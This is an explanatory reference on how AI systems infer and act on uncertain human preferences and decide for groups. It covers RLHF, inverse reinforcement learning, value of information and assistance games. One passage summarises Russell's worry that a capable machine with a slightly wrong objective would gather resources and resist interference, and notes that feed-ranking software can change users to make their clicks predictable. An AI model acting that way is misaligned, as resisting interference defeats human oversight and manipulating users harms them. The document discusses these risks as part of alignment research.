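# Acting on uncertain human preferences and deciding for groups: a reference on AI decision-making

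## Two problems: not knowing what people want, and people wanting different things

Many AI systems act on behalf of people, for example by answering a question, booking a trip or running the heating in a building. A person the system acts for is called its *principal*. A system with one principal has to work out what that person wants from incomplete evidence. A system with several has to do this for each of them, and then do something that some of them may not like. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, supplies most of the tools for handling the uncertainty. To handle the disagreement, researchers use social choice theory, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* as the mathematical study of how differing individual preferences become collective decisions.

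Setting the temperature in a shared office involves both problems. In *Towards Resolving Thermal Comfort Conflicts in Shared Spaces*, von Frankenberg (2021) imagines an ordinary summer morning in an open-plan office. The indoor air is 21 °C, the occupants can vote on the temperature in an app, and the building's software has to pick a setting. The app receives six votes for warmer air, two for cooler air, and one for no change. Another occupant, who feels comfortable, does not vote.

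The votes don't fully show what people want. One of the people asking for cooler air wears a suit and has the sun on his back, so he may want a lower temperature or only want the blind down. Silence is also hard to interpret. Of 100 people von Frankenberg surveyed about shared spaces, four said they keep quiet about discomfort when they expect their request to leave others dissatisfied, and one felt uneasy about complaining from a low rank in the company. Even when a resident overrides the controls, the reason can be discomfort, a clash of schedules or worry about the bill, as Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, a review of 541 studies.

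Even if a long talk with each person made clear what they all want, some would still want the room warmer and others cooler. Such disagreements are common, with 46% of von Frankenberg's respondents reporting at least one about temperature a month. Many voting systems average the requests, which she says tends to produce general dissatisfaction instead of consensus. For the imagined office, she proposes warming the room, giving a desk fan to one of the two people who feel hot and closing a blind for the other. This avoids part of the conflict where fans and blinds are available. If the room has only one dial, someone will not get the temperature they want. Korus-Du and colleagues add that accurately predicting one resident's preference cannot establish whose preference should set the temperature.

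### One person's wants in numbers

A *preference* here is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, all things considered. Ruth, who works in the office, prefers 23 °C to 21 °C if she would rank 23 higher after weighing her comfort, the energy bill and the mood of her colleagues. Comfort is narrower than preference but easier to compute. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) includes a simulation of three people with different clothes and activities, one cleaning a house in a T-shirt and another writing at a desk in long sleeves. A standard formula predicts how each person will feel on a scale from −3 (very cold) to 3 (very hot), and a person counts as better off the closer the prediction is to zero. This kind of formula doesn't account for the occupant in von Frankenberg's office whose main motive is to save energy.

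A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers and gambles can be ranked by their *expected utility*, the average of the numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. Suppose Ruth's numbers are 10 for 23 °C, 4 for 21 °C and 0 for 19 °C. She likes 23 °C best, and the gaps between the numbers show which risks she would take. A gamble with a 30% chance of 23 °C and a 70% chance of 19 °C has an expected utility of 3, so she would rather have 21 °C for certain. If the chance of 23 °C were 50%, the expected utility would be 5 and she would take the gamble. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the idea from the seventeenth century to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions can be viewed as maximising expected utility. One of the conditions is transitivity, which means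 that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

The software does not know Ruth's utilities. Suppose its designers allow for two possibilities. Either she has the preferences just described, or she prefers 21 °C, with a utility of 10 for 21 °C and 0 for 23 °C. Before it has any evidence, the software gives each possibility a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are its *prior*. Under this prior, 21 °C has an expected utility of 7 and 23 °C has 5, so 21 °C is the better choice.

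Then Ruth presses a button marked "warmer". If she prefers 23 °C, the chance of that press was, say, 80%. If she prefers 21 °C it was 20%, since she might have been sitting in a draught. By Bayes' rule the probability that she prefers 23 °C is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A system's *posterior* is the set of probabilities it gives to rival hypotheses after seeing evidence. With this posterior, 23 °C has an expected utility of 8 and 21 °C has 5.2, so the better choice changes from 21 °C to 23 °C. A *policy* is a rule for what a system does in each situation. The policy here is "hold 21 °C until Ruth presses the button, then go to 23 °C".

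### Fixed objectives and uncertain ones

Most machines do not work this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses "standard model" for the usual arrangement, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. A thermostat set to hold 21 °C at a wall sensor is an example. It cannot treat anything Ruth does as evidence that 21 °C is the wrong temperature. If she opens a window, the heating burns more fuel. Korus-Du and colleagues note that control engineering can likewise optimise a defined objective very well while treating residents as disturbances.

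A thermostat with a wrong objective does little harm because it can do so little. Russell is concerned about machines that can do much more. People are bad at stating everything they care about, and a highly capable machine with a slightly wrong objective would still take steps to secure it, which could include gathering resources and resisting interference. His example from existing technology is the software that selects social media posts. If its objective is clicks, it can score well by showing people what they like, but also by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict.

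In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible* as an alternative:

1. The machine's sole aim is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses the word "behaviour" broadly, to include commands, requests, permissions, inaction, and the objects and institutions that people have built.

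Uncertainty about the objective matters when the machine can get more evidence about it. If no more evidence can ever arrive, Russell accepts that the machine can simply average over the possibilities and maximise the result. With the prior above, the software could take the average values, 7 for 21 °C and 5 for 23 °C, as its fixed objective. But once Ruth can press the button, software that did this would ignore it, and would do worse by her than software that keeps the two possibilities separate. Russell and his colleagues work this out in *assistance games*, models in which a human and a machine share one goal that only the human knows at the start.

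It is unclear how far the principles can guide the design of a real system. The 80% and 20% in the example were invented. If the designers guessed wrongly how behaviour relates to preference, the posterior would be wrong, and Ruth might press the button without getting heat or get heat she never wanted.

### How language models learn from comparisons

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the best-known method for training language models on human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats their three-step process as the standard recipe.

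First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learns to imitate those answers. InstructGPT's developers used about 13,000 prompts for this.

People then compare the model's answers. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. From the rankings, the developers fitted a *reward model*, a learned function that scores an answer by predicting how much people will like it. The fitting assumes that people choose noisily, according to the Bradley–Terry model. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, a person will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when the lead is one point.

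In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting point. Labellers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF has since become one of several training stages, and Lambert lists it alongside imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

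This approach only partly follows Russell's principles. The objective comes from human behaviour, in the form of comparisons. But the reward model stays fixed while the language model trains, so its mistakes carry over to the language model until someone collects new comparisons and refits the reward model.

RLHF also conflates uncertainty about what people want with disagreement between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview with the same title as Lambert's book, treats the feedback as partial observations of an underlying utility function. That makes sense for one person. But OpenAI had about 40 labellers, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreements must have been mistakes or close calls, and others must have arisen because the labellers wanted different things.

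A reward model cannot distinguish careless choices from real disagreement. Suppose answer A wins 73 out of 100 comparisons with answer B. Everybody may mildly prefer A, with some people choosing carelessly, or 73 people may firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. The fitted scores put A about one point ahead in both cases, although people lose out only in the second. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators really do disagree, fitting a reward model not only estimates preferences but also combines them, with the trade-offs hidden inside the method. Collecting several labels for each comparison would help show where annotators disagree, but most of OpenAI's comparisons had a single labeller because of cost. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained a model on a particular group's preferences, and they thought it impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences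 at once.

### Why full knowledge does not settle the matter

Inferring people's preferences more accurately would not remove the disagreement between them. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena share a room with one dial, and each wants a different setting. Even if the software has all three exact utility functions, no single setting gives everyone what they want.

| Setting | Ruth | Omar | Lena | Total | Lowest |
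|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 °C | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 21 °C | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| 23 °C | 10 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 3 |

A majority vote picks 19 °C, because Omar and Lena both like it best. Maximizing total utility gives 23 °C, and maximizing the utility of the worst-off person gives 21 °C. Each of these is a *social choice rule*, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision or ranking. The rules give different answers even though the table fully describes what Ruth, Omar and Lena want.

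The rules also differ in how much the software has to learn before it can apply them. Voting needs only *ordinal* information, which is each person's ranking of the options. For example, Omar likes 19 °C best, then 21 °C, then 23 °C. Adding needs *cardinal* information, which also includes how much better one option is than another. For Ruth, the step from 21 °C to 23 °C is worth one and a half times the step from 19 °C to 21 °C.

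Cardinal information about each person separately is still not enough. The numbers in a utility function have no natural unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If all of Ruth's numbers are divided by five, to get 0, 0.8 and 2, they still describe the same choices and the same gambles. But the totals become 12, 10.8 and 8, so adding utilities now picks 19 °C, and the rule that protects the worst-off now picks 23 °C. Only the result of the vote is unchanged. Before anyone can add utilities, someone has to judge how a gain for Ruth compares with a loss for Omar, and they can't learn this by observing the choices either one makes for themselves.

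Russell's principles do not supply it either. They direct the machine to realise human preferences, but Russell lists as an open problem what it should do when its actions affect more than one person. His slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* point to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that supports a weighted sum of utilities under certain conditions, but someone must still choose the weights. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) urges developers to address such questions openly, including who should give feedback in the first place.

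Some critics think preferences are the wrong starting point. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject both the view that a system should match one principal's preferences and the view that it should maximise the combined preferences of many. They argue that it should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. For the office, this would mean agreeing on how to run the heating rather than on a temperature. That may well be easier, but the system still needs a way to proceed when Omar and Ruth want different standards.

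The difficulty can also arise when people have the same tastes. In *Sustainable Heating with Karma*, Farjadnia, Elokda and colleagues (2026) simulated ten January days in a Stockholm apartment with four units. The requested temperature was 22 °C in every unit, and the controller had access to every request. The heat budget for the whole apartment was 375 watt-hours per half-hour, roughly what it needed with all the windows shut, but the window in one unit opened about twice a day.

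When the controller shared out the heat in proportion to what each unit requested, all four became less comfortable, because the unit with the open window requested more and left less for the others. Farjadnia and colleagues then tried a scheme in which each unit spends from a stock of tokens whenever heat runs short. The unit with the open window used up its tokens and became much colder, while the others were barely affected. The researchers consider this a success because they regard so much window-opening as waste. Someone who opens a window because the room is damp might see it differently, and the set points can't settle the disagreement because they were identical in all four units.

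## What a preference is and what behaviour reveals about it

People use the word "preference" for several things. A *choice* is what a person does. A *stated preference* is what she says she wants. An *informed preference* is what she would choose if she knew and understood the facts available at the time and had thought the matter through. *Welfare* is how well her life goes for her. A ranking of outcomes "all things considered" is closest to an informed preference, but AI systems learn mostly from choices and statements.

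Any two of these can differ. When people misunderstand their options, their choices depart from their informed preferences. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) describe an analysis of New York City data in which 47% of people summoned to court for low-level offences failed to appear. When researchers redesigned the form to put the time and place of the hearing near the top, failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points, so some of the absentees had probably not understood the form, rather than decided to stay away.

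People's choices also differ from what they say they value. An audit of Facebook found that its Feed, which ranks posts by predicted engagement, placed posts from friends of the other race lower for both white and Black users in the United States. When asked, users said they valued the two groups' posts about equally. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) discuss the audit in *The Inversion Problem* and attribute the difference to quick, automatic clicking.

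Statements of preference can be uninformed too. A man may say that he wants money, and confirm it when asked, because he has never imagined being rich with nobody to spend the money with. Statements can also conflict with welfare. A woman who says she wants less screen time may be worse off if she gets it, because she used some of that time to claim benefits. Even an informed preference can conflict with a person's own welfare, as when someone gives a kidney to a stranger knowing the harm and risk to herself.

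### The inversion problem

The remaining pair is choice and welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a smart pantry that learns what to stock by observing what its owner eats. The owner eats Doritos whenever they are in front of him and wishes he didn't, so he has always kept only a few small bags in the house. The pantry sees that he finishes every bag and starts ordering bigger ones. It predicts his eating very well, and he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants.

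They call this an *inversion problem*. The designers care about a mental state, such as a preference, but can measure only behaviour, so they have to infer the state from the behaviour. Similarly, a submarine's sonar measures how long echoes take to return, and the crew can turn those times into distances only because physicists know how sound travels through water. For the pantry, inferring what the owner wants from what he eats requires psychology. More data on what he eats would improve the predictions without showing what he wants.

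The problem also affects systems that learn from experts. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, yet Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no algorithm for automating medical judgements that allowed for fatigue. Most developers don't collect data on hours worked. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* extends the point to RLHF, where labellers also get tired and some may answer strategically.

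### The noisy-choice model

To work backwards from behaviour, a system needs an assumption about how people choose. The simplest is that they always choose what they prefer, which is the starting point of choice-based welfare economics. A weaker assumption is that they make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. The *noisy-choice model* turns this into a formula. If option *a* has utility u(a), a person chooses it with probability

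P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / Σ exp(β × u(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available options *b*. The number β (beta) measures how rational the designers assume the person to be. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula from the first step of fitting a reward model.

Rawat and Rust's survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this formula independently. Machine-learning researchers usually treat the randomness as mistakes, while economists more often suppose that the person is choosing well for reasons the observer cannot see. The probabilities are the same either way, but a system that corrects "mistakes" would do harm if the person had good reasons.

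Suppose Ruth can have soup or salad for lunch. The software assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that soup is better for her by one unit of utility and that salad is better by one unit. She then orders soup three days in a row.

At β = 1, she orders soup with probability 73% if she prefers it and 27% if she prefers salad. Each soup order therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers soup by e, about 2.72. Three soup orders multiply the odds by e³, about 20.1, which raises the probability that she prefers soup from 50% to 20.1/21.1, or about 95%.

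At β = 0.1, the two probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5%. Three orders multiply the odds by only e^0.3, about 1.35, so the probability rises to 1.35/2.35, or about 57%. Ruth would have to order soup thirty times to bring it to 95%.

Ruth did the same thing in both calculations, and the difference comes entirely from β. The designers can't easily infer β from her orders, because the formula contains only the product of β and utility. Doubling β and halving all the utilities would leave every prediction unchanged.

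The model also treats each mistake as independent. If Ruth orders soup because it is at the top of the menu, her third order has the same cause as her first and adds very little evidence about what she prefers. The pantry is an extreme case, because temptation pushes the owner the same way every time.

Methods of this kind can still work well in a narrow domain. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the general name for using a person's behaviour to infer a *reward function*, which scores what happens at each step. Rawat and Rust describe how applying it to data from 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. It may work well here partly because drivers are seldom tempted by a route the way people are tempted by snacks.

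### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

Suppose the pantry's owner is one unit better off if he leaves the Doritos alone, but an open bag adds a pull of two units towards eating them at the moment of choice. At β = 1, he eats them with probability 73%. So does a man who is one unit better off eating them and feels no such pull. We couldn't tell the two men apart by watching them choose in front of an open bag, however many times we watched.

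He buys only small bags of Doritos, which might suggest that he really wants to eat fewer of them. But this assumes that he thinks clearly in the shop and gives in to temptation in the kitchen. He might instead love Doritos and be irrationally strict with himself when shopping.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Watching the person in more situations would not help, since the observer already knows what she would do in them.

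Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does at each moment.
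- The person wants the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

A program for any of these needs only a description of the person's behaviour and a few extra lines. A program for any other explanation must also generate the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter. A believable explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

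Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim about believable explanations but do not prove it. The result about opposites doesn't depend on it. If we take any believable account of a person and reverse both the reward function and the planner, so that the planner seeks low scores instead of high ones, the new account predicts the same behaviour and is almost as simple. A system that relied on simplicity alone could not determine whether the pantry's owner wanted to be healthy or ill.

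People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake, which they did not get from observation alone. A machine would need such assumptions too. It could assume that people are roughly rational, which rules out the possibility that someone always picks the worst option. Or it could learn people's biases on tasks where their goal is known and use them to interpret behaviour elsewhere, although researchers who tried to learn biases from data ran into practical difficulties.

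A third possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a very strong poker hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be relying on his confidence. If Alice were a program, one could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. That would require knowing what the program's variables stood for, which is much harder to establish for a brain.

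### What happens when the choice model is wrong

Any practical system has to adopt some model of human choice, and the model will be wrong to some degree. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows which errors matter, assuming that the system has observed enough to know the person's behaviour exactly.

In this setting, the system ranks every policy correctly even if the noisy-choice model uses the wrong β, although β made a large difference to the system's confidence when it had only three lunches to go on. But the ranking can be wrong if the person's β varies, for example if she chooses more carelessly when tired. The system can still identify the best action in each situation, whatever the pattern of her mistakes, as long as she takes that action more often than any other. The pantry's owner doesn't meet that condition,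 because he usually eats the Doritos.

Other errors do more damage. Even a small mistake about how steeply a person discounts the future, or about the likely results of her actions, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function. Someone who skips the gym may care little about her health, or may care a great deal but be impatient. Assuming perfect rationality is worse still, because any departure from it can make the inferred reward function wrong. Even if the choice model was right, a reward function that works where the system learned it may fail in a new environment. This is a serious limitation because designers often want to learn people's preferences so that a system can act in new situations.

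Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that a tiny error in the model of the person can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward, but their proof requires the person to deviate from the model at exactly the actions the system happened to observe. They also prove that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model if, roughly, making chocolate more rewarding never makes a chocolate-lover switch to vanilla. In their experiments, with simulated biases and with human data, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

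Skalse and Abate object that it is unclear when the condition holds, and Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Much of the disagreement seems to come from different assumptions about how many reward functions fit the data best. Hong and colleagues assume there is only one, whereas Skalse and Abate allow for many that fit equally well. These can differ widely when the system gets the person's patience or beliefs wrong.

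How well a system infers preferences also depends on whether it knows what kind of irrationality affects the person's choices. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a system that knew the bias with one that assumed noisy choice. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one case, a person who could see only a few steps ahead walked to a nearby reward because a better one was out of sight. The system that assumed noisy choice inferred that the nearby reward could not be much worse than the other one. When the system knew the bias, some kinds of irrationality made behaviour more informative.

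### Inferring biases and goals together

A system can also infer the bias along with the preference. Suppose the designers of the pantry allow for two kinds of owner, the man who likes Doritos and the man who is tempted by them, and assume that temptation acts only when a bag is open. Under these assumptions, the man who likes Doritos leaves them on the shelf in the shop with probability 27%, and the tempted man does so with probability 73%. If the owner leaves them there three times, the probability that he is the tempted man rises from 50% to 95%, by the same arithmetic as for the soup. The system can distinguish the two kinds of owner from shopping data because the designers decided beforehand where temptation acts.

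*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) describes an assistant along these lines. It suggests actions to a user and starts out uncertain about the user's goal and biases. The assistant assumes that the user first thinks of an action and then decides whether to switch to the suggested one, and it models both steps with the noisy-choice formula. Each time the user accepts or refuses a suggestion, it updates the probabilities of the possible goals and biases. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a stockroom, users did better with this assistant than with systems that learned the goal and then took over. An assistant that inferred biases also outperformed one that did not. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers supplied the range of possible biases.

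More recent work tries to infer more about a person. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates the attention biases of people who plan using a simplified picture of a task that leaves some things out. It looks for the biases that make a person's observed actions most probable, taking account of all the simplified pictures she might have had in mind. *MindZero* (2026) is about inferring a user's beliefs and goals together while the user is still acting. An exact calculation is often infeasible, because the system would have to work out what a person would do under each of the endless possible combinations of beliefs and goals.

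Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Observation to Intervention* whether a system can detect a user's bias. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, but the system observes only his choices. If an option succeeds half the time and the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes, it seems to him to succeed 70% of the time. He then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option does succeed 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that the system cannot tell these two users apart, however many choices it observes.

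Confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, is easier to detect if the system can intervene by making the user's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. The researchers calculate how many failures are needed for any chosen error rate, provided the user was already very confident in the option. But the test can miss a fixed bias. A user who overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly will react to a run of failures just as an unbiased user does. A company that deliberately made its customers' choices fail would also need a good justification, even if it learned something about them.

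### Incomplete, inconsistent and changing preferences

All of these methods assume that a reward or utility function exists. But a person's preferences may be *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Suppose Ruth has two job offers, one close to her ageing parents and one with more interesting work, and she cannot rank them. If she were indifferent, an extra £10 a month from either job would decide the matter, but she still cannot rank them with the extra money. A noisy-choice model cannot represent this. If she favoured each job equally often, the model would give them equal utility and predict that a small bonus for one would make her favour it more often.

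Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that such gaps are unavoidable. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so if Berlin was right, no utility function can fully represent what people value. This argument is part of Spizzirri's wider case against aligning AI to any fixed statement of human values.

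A system could work with a partial ranking and rule out only options that are worse than another in every respect. Spizzirri replies that the system must still act, so it has to weigh the values against each other, pick arbitrarily or ask. That is true, but asking Ruth about a job offer is little trouble, and for smaller decisions an arbitrary pick may be fine. The partial ranking would at least stop the system from giving up a job near her parents for an extra £10 a month.

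Preferences can also be *inconsistent*. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people describe their own values. In another study, researchers asked people about a set of gambles and then argued for one of the answers, and some people changed their minds about which answer was rational. No single utility function over the outcomes fits choices that change with the wording of a question. Designers could treat the variation as noise, as a bias to correct, or as part of what people care about, but they cannot determine from the data which to do.

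Preferences also change. Habits can outlast the preferences that formed them, as the Stanford chapter notes, so old behaviour may be a poor guide to what someone wants now. Ludwig and colleagues hold that a decision that was right on the information available at the time does not become a mistake because the person's preferences later change. That seems reasonable for judging past decisions, but it doesn't settle whether a pension adviser should serve a client's wishes at 30 or the different wishes the client is likely to have at 70.

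Preferences are even harder to infer from behaviour when the system itself changes that behaviour. Suppose an advertisement leads someone to buy a product she had never wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that two explanations fit her behaviour equally well. She may be acting on a new preference, or the advertisement may have overridden her existing preferences. A system that assumes buyers are always rational would count the sale as a success.

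The most basic objection is that a person may have no settled preference for the system to discover. If an irrelevant number can change what someone will pay for chocolate, perhaps she had no price in mind until somebody asked. The objection is more plausible for unfamiliar questions than for everyday ones, since most people already know whether they like being cold.

Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing how settled a choice is by giving a small random sample of users extra information and suggestions, then seeing how many change their minds. People who have reached their most considered judgement should do so less often. But stubborn people would also pass this test. Biechy and colleagues treat a user who sticks to an option through repeated failures as biased, whereas Ludwig and colleagues would take a refusal to change as a sign of considered judgement. To distinguish stubbornness from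 considered judgement, a system would need to know whether the new information should have changed the person's mind, which depends partly on what she wants.

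## Planning and asking when one person's preferences are uncertain

A system that infers a person's preferences from their behaviour usually ends up with several candidate utility functions and a probability for each. Its best action then depends on whether it can learn more before acting.

### Acting on the average

Suppose no more evidence can arrive. For each action, the system can work out the expected utility under each candidate function and then average the results, using its probabilities for the candidates. Both steps are sums, so their order doesn't matter. Write b(θ) for the probability of candidate θ, u_θ for its utility function, and P(o | a) for the chance that action *a* leads to outcome *o*. Then

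Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_o P(o | a) u_θ(o) = Σ_o P(o | a) [Σ_θ b(θ) u_θ(o)].

The part in square brackets is an ordinary utility function, the average of the candidates. A planner that can't learn anything more therefore behaves exactly like one that is certain that this average is the true utility function. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues prove this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) for a robot that has finished learning from its user and now works alone.

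An option can have the highest average utility even if no candidate utility function ranks it first. The office software gave equal probability to Ruth preferring 21 °C and 23 °C, so those settings had average utilities of 7 and 5. If 22 °C were worth 8 to her in either case, the software should choose it, even though another setting would suit her better in each case. Averaging also requires the candidate utility functions to share a common scale, and the same difficulty arises when combining different people's utilities.

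### What a question is worth

The calculation changes if the software can ask Ruth first. Suppose the choice is again between 21 °C and 23 °C. If the software acts now, it picks 21 °C for an expected utility of 7. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it can pick the setting she prefers, for a utility of 10. Asking therefore adds 3 to the expected utility, so the software should ask if the time and annoyance of answering would lower Ruth's utility by less than 3.

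Decision theorists call this quantity the *value of information*. Let V(b) be the expected utility of the best action when the system's probabilities are *b*, and let b_y be its posterior after answer *y*. The value of a question *q* is

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b).

Suppose Ruth's answer is right only 80% of the time. If she answers "23", the effect is the same as when she pressed the "warmer" button, and the best action is worth 8. If she answers "21", the probability that she prefers 23 °C falls to 20%, and the best action is worth 8.8. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is 8.4 and the question is worth only 1.4. The question is worth even less if the software is already fairly sure that she prefers 23 °C.

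| Probability that Ruth prefers 23 °C | Expected utility of acting now | Value of a fully reliable answer | Value of an 80% reliable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, an unreliable answer of "21" would lower the probability from 95% to 83%, but the software would still choose 23 °C. The answer is informative but can't change the decision, so a system that picks questions by how much they reduce its uncertainty can waste people's time.

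Another common method is to keep asking until the system's confidence passes a threshold, but this ignores the stakes. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on two guessing games, where identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. A question that raises the chance of a correct guess by five percentage points is therefore worth 0.05 points for the animal and 0.5 for the disease. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1 points, only the one about the disease is worth asking. The researchers had the models estimate each question's value and ask only when it exceeded the penalty. Across four tasks, including flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

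Sometimes the least burdensome way to find out what someone wants is to act and see whether they object. Suppose a question lowers Ruth's utility by 1 unit, so that asking first gives an expected utility of 9. If the software instead sets 21 °C and she corrects the temperature when it is wrong, each correction lowers her utility by 1.5 units. She needs to correct it half the time, so the expected utility is 9.25. If she had no way to correct it, acting at once would give only 7.

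*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into an assistant called REVOIR. A language model proposes several readings of a request and weighs them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the likely answers to a question and the likely corrections to an action. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as one for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. On ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models tended to ask for less clarification when given more reasoning effort, apparently because they used it to compose a better answer.

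The users in these tests were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too early. Suppose an assistant is booking dinner for Ruth. A nearby restaurant is worth 6 to her. A seafood restaurant at the top of a hill is worth 10 if she likes seafood and doesn't mind the climb, and 0 otherwise. Each condition independently has a 50% chance of being true. Asking about only one condition gains nothing, because even after a "yes" the seafood restaurant is worth only 5 on average, so a planner that looks one question ahead would ask about neither. Asking about both raises the expected value to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7, a gain of 1 over booking the nearby restaurant.

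The right question also depends on why the assistant is unsure. *Vision* (2026) suggests that an assistant relying on what most people like should ask about a person's general preference, such as whether she usually wants the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If it knows her habits but not her situation, it could ask whether she is using the screen right now. If a sensor is briefly unreliable, the assistant may do better to wait.

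### Assistance games

People also inform a machine by what they do, and they may act differently if they know that it is learning from them. Assistance games include both players' choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define one by:

- a set of states of the world, S;
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and one for the robot, A_R;
- the probability T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
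- a set Θ of possible preferences, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that the two players share;
- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The best pair of policies maximises the expected value of Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ). Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although the rules don't require either. The off-switch game, which the next section covers, is a small assistance game. With several human players, each might gain by misleading the robot, which a later section discusses.

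Planning is easier if the designers fix the human's policy, π_H(a_H | s, θ), which gives the probability of each human action for each possible preference. The human then becomes part of the robot's environment, and θ becomes a hidden part of the state. This turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state. After each human action, the robot updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

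b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ).

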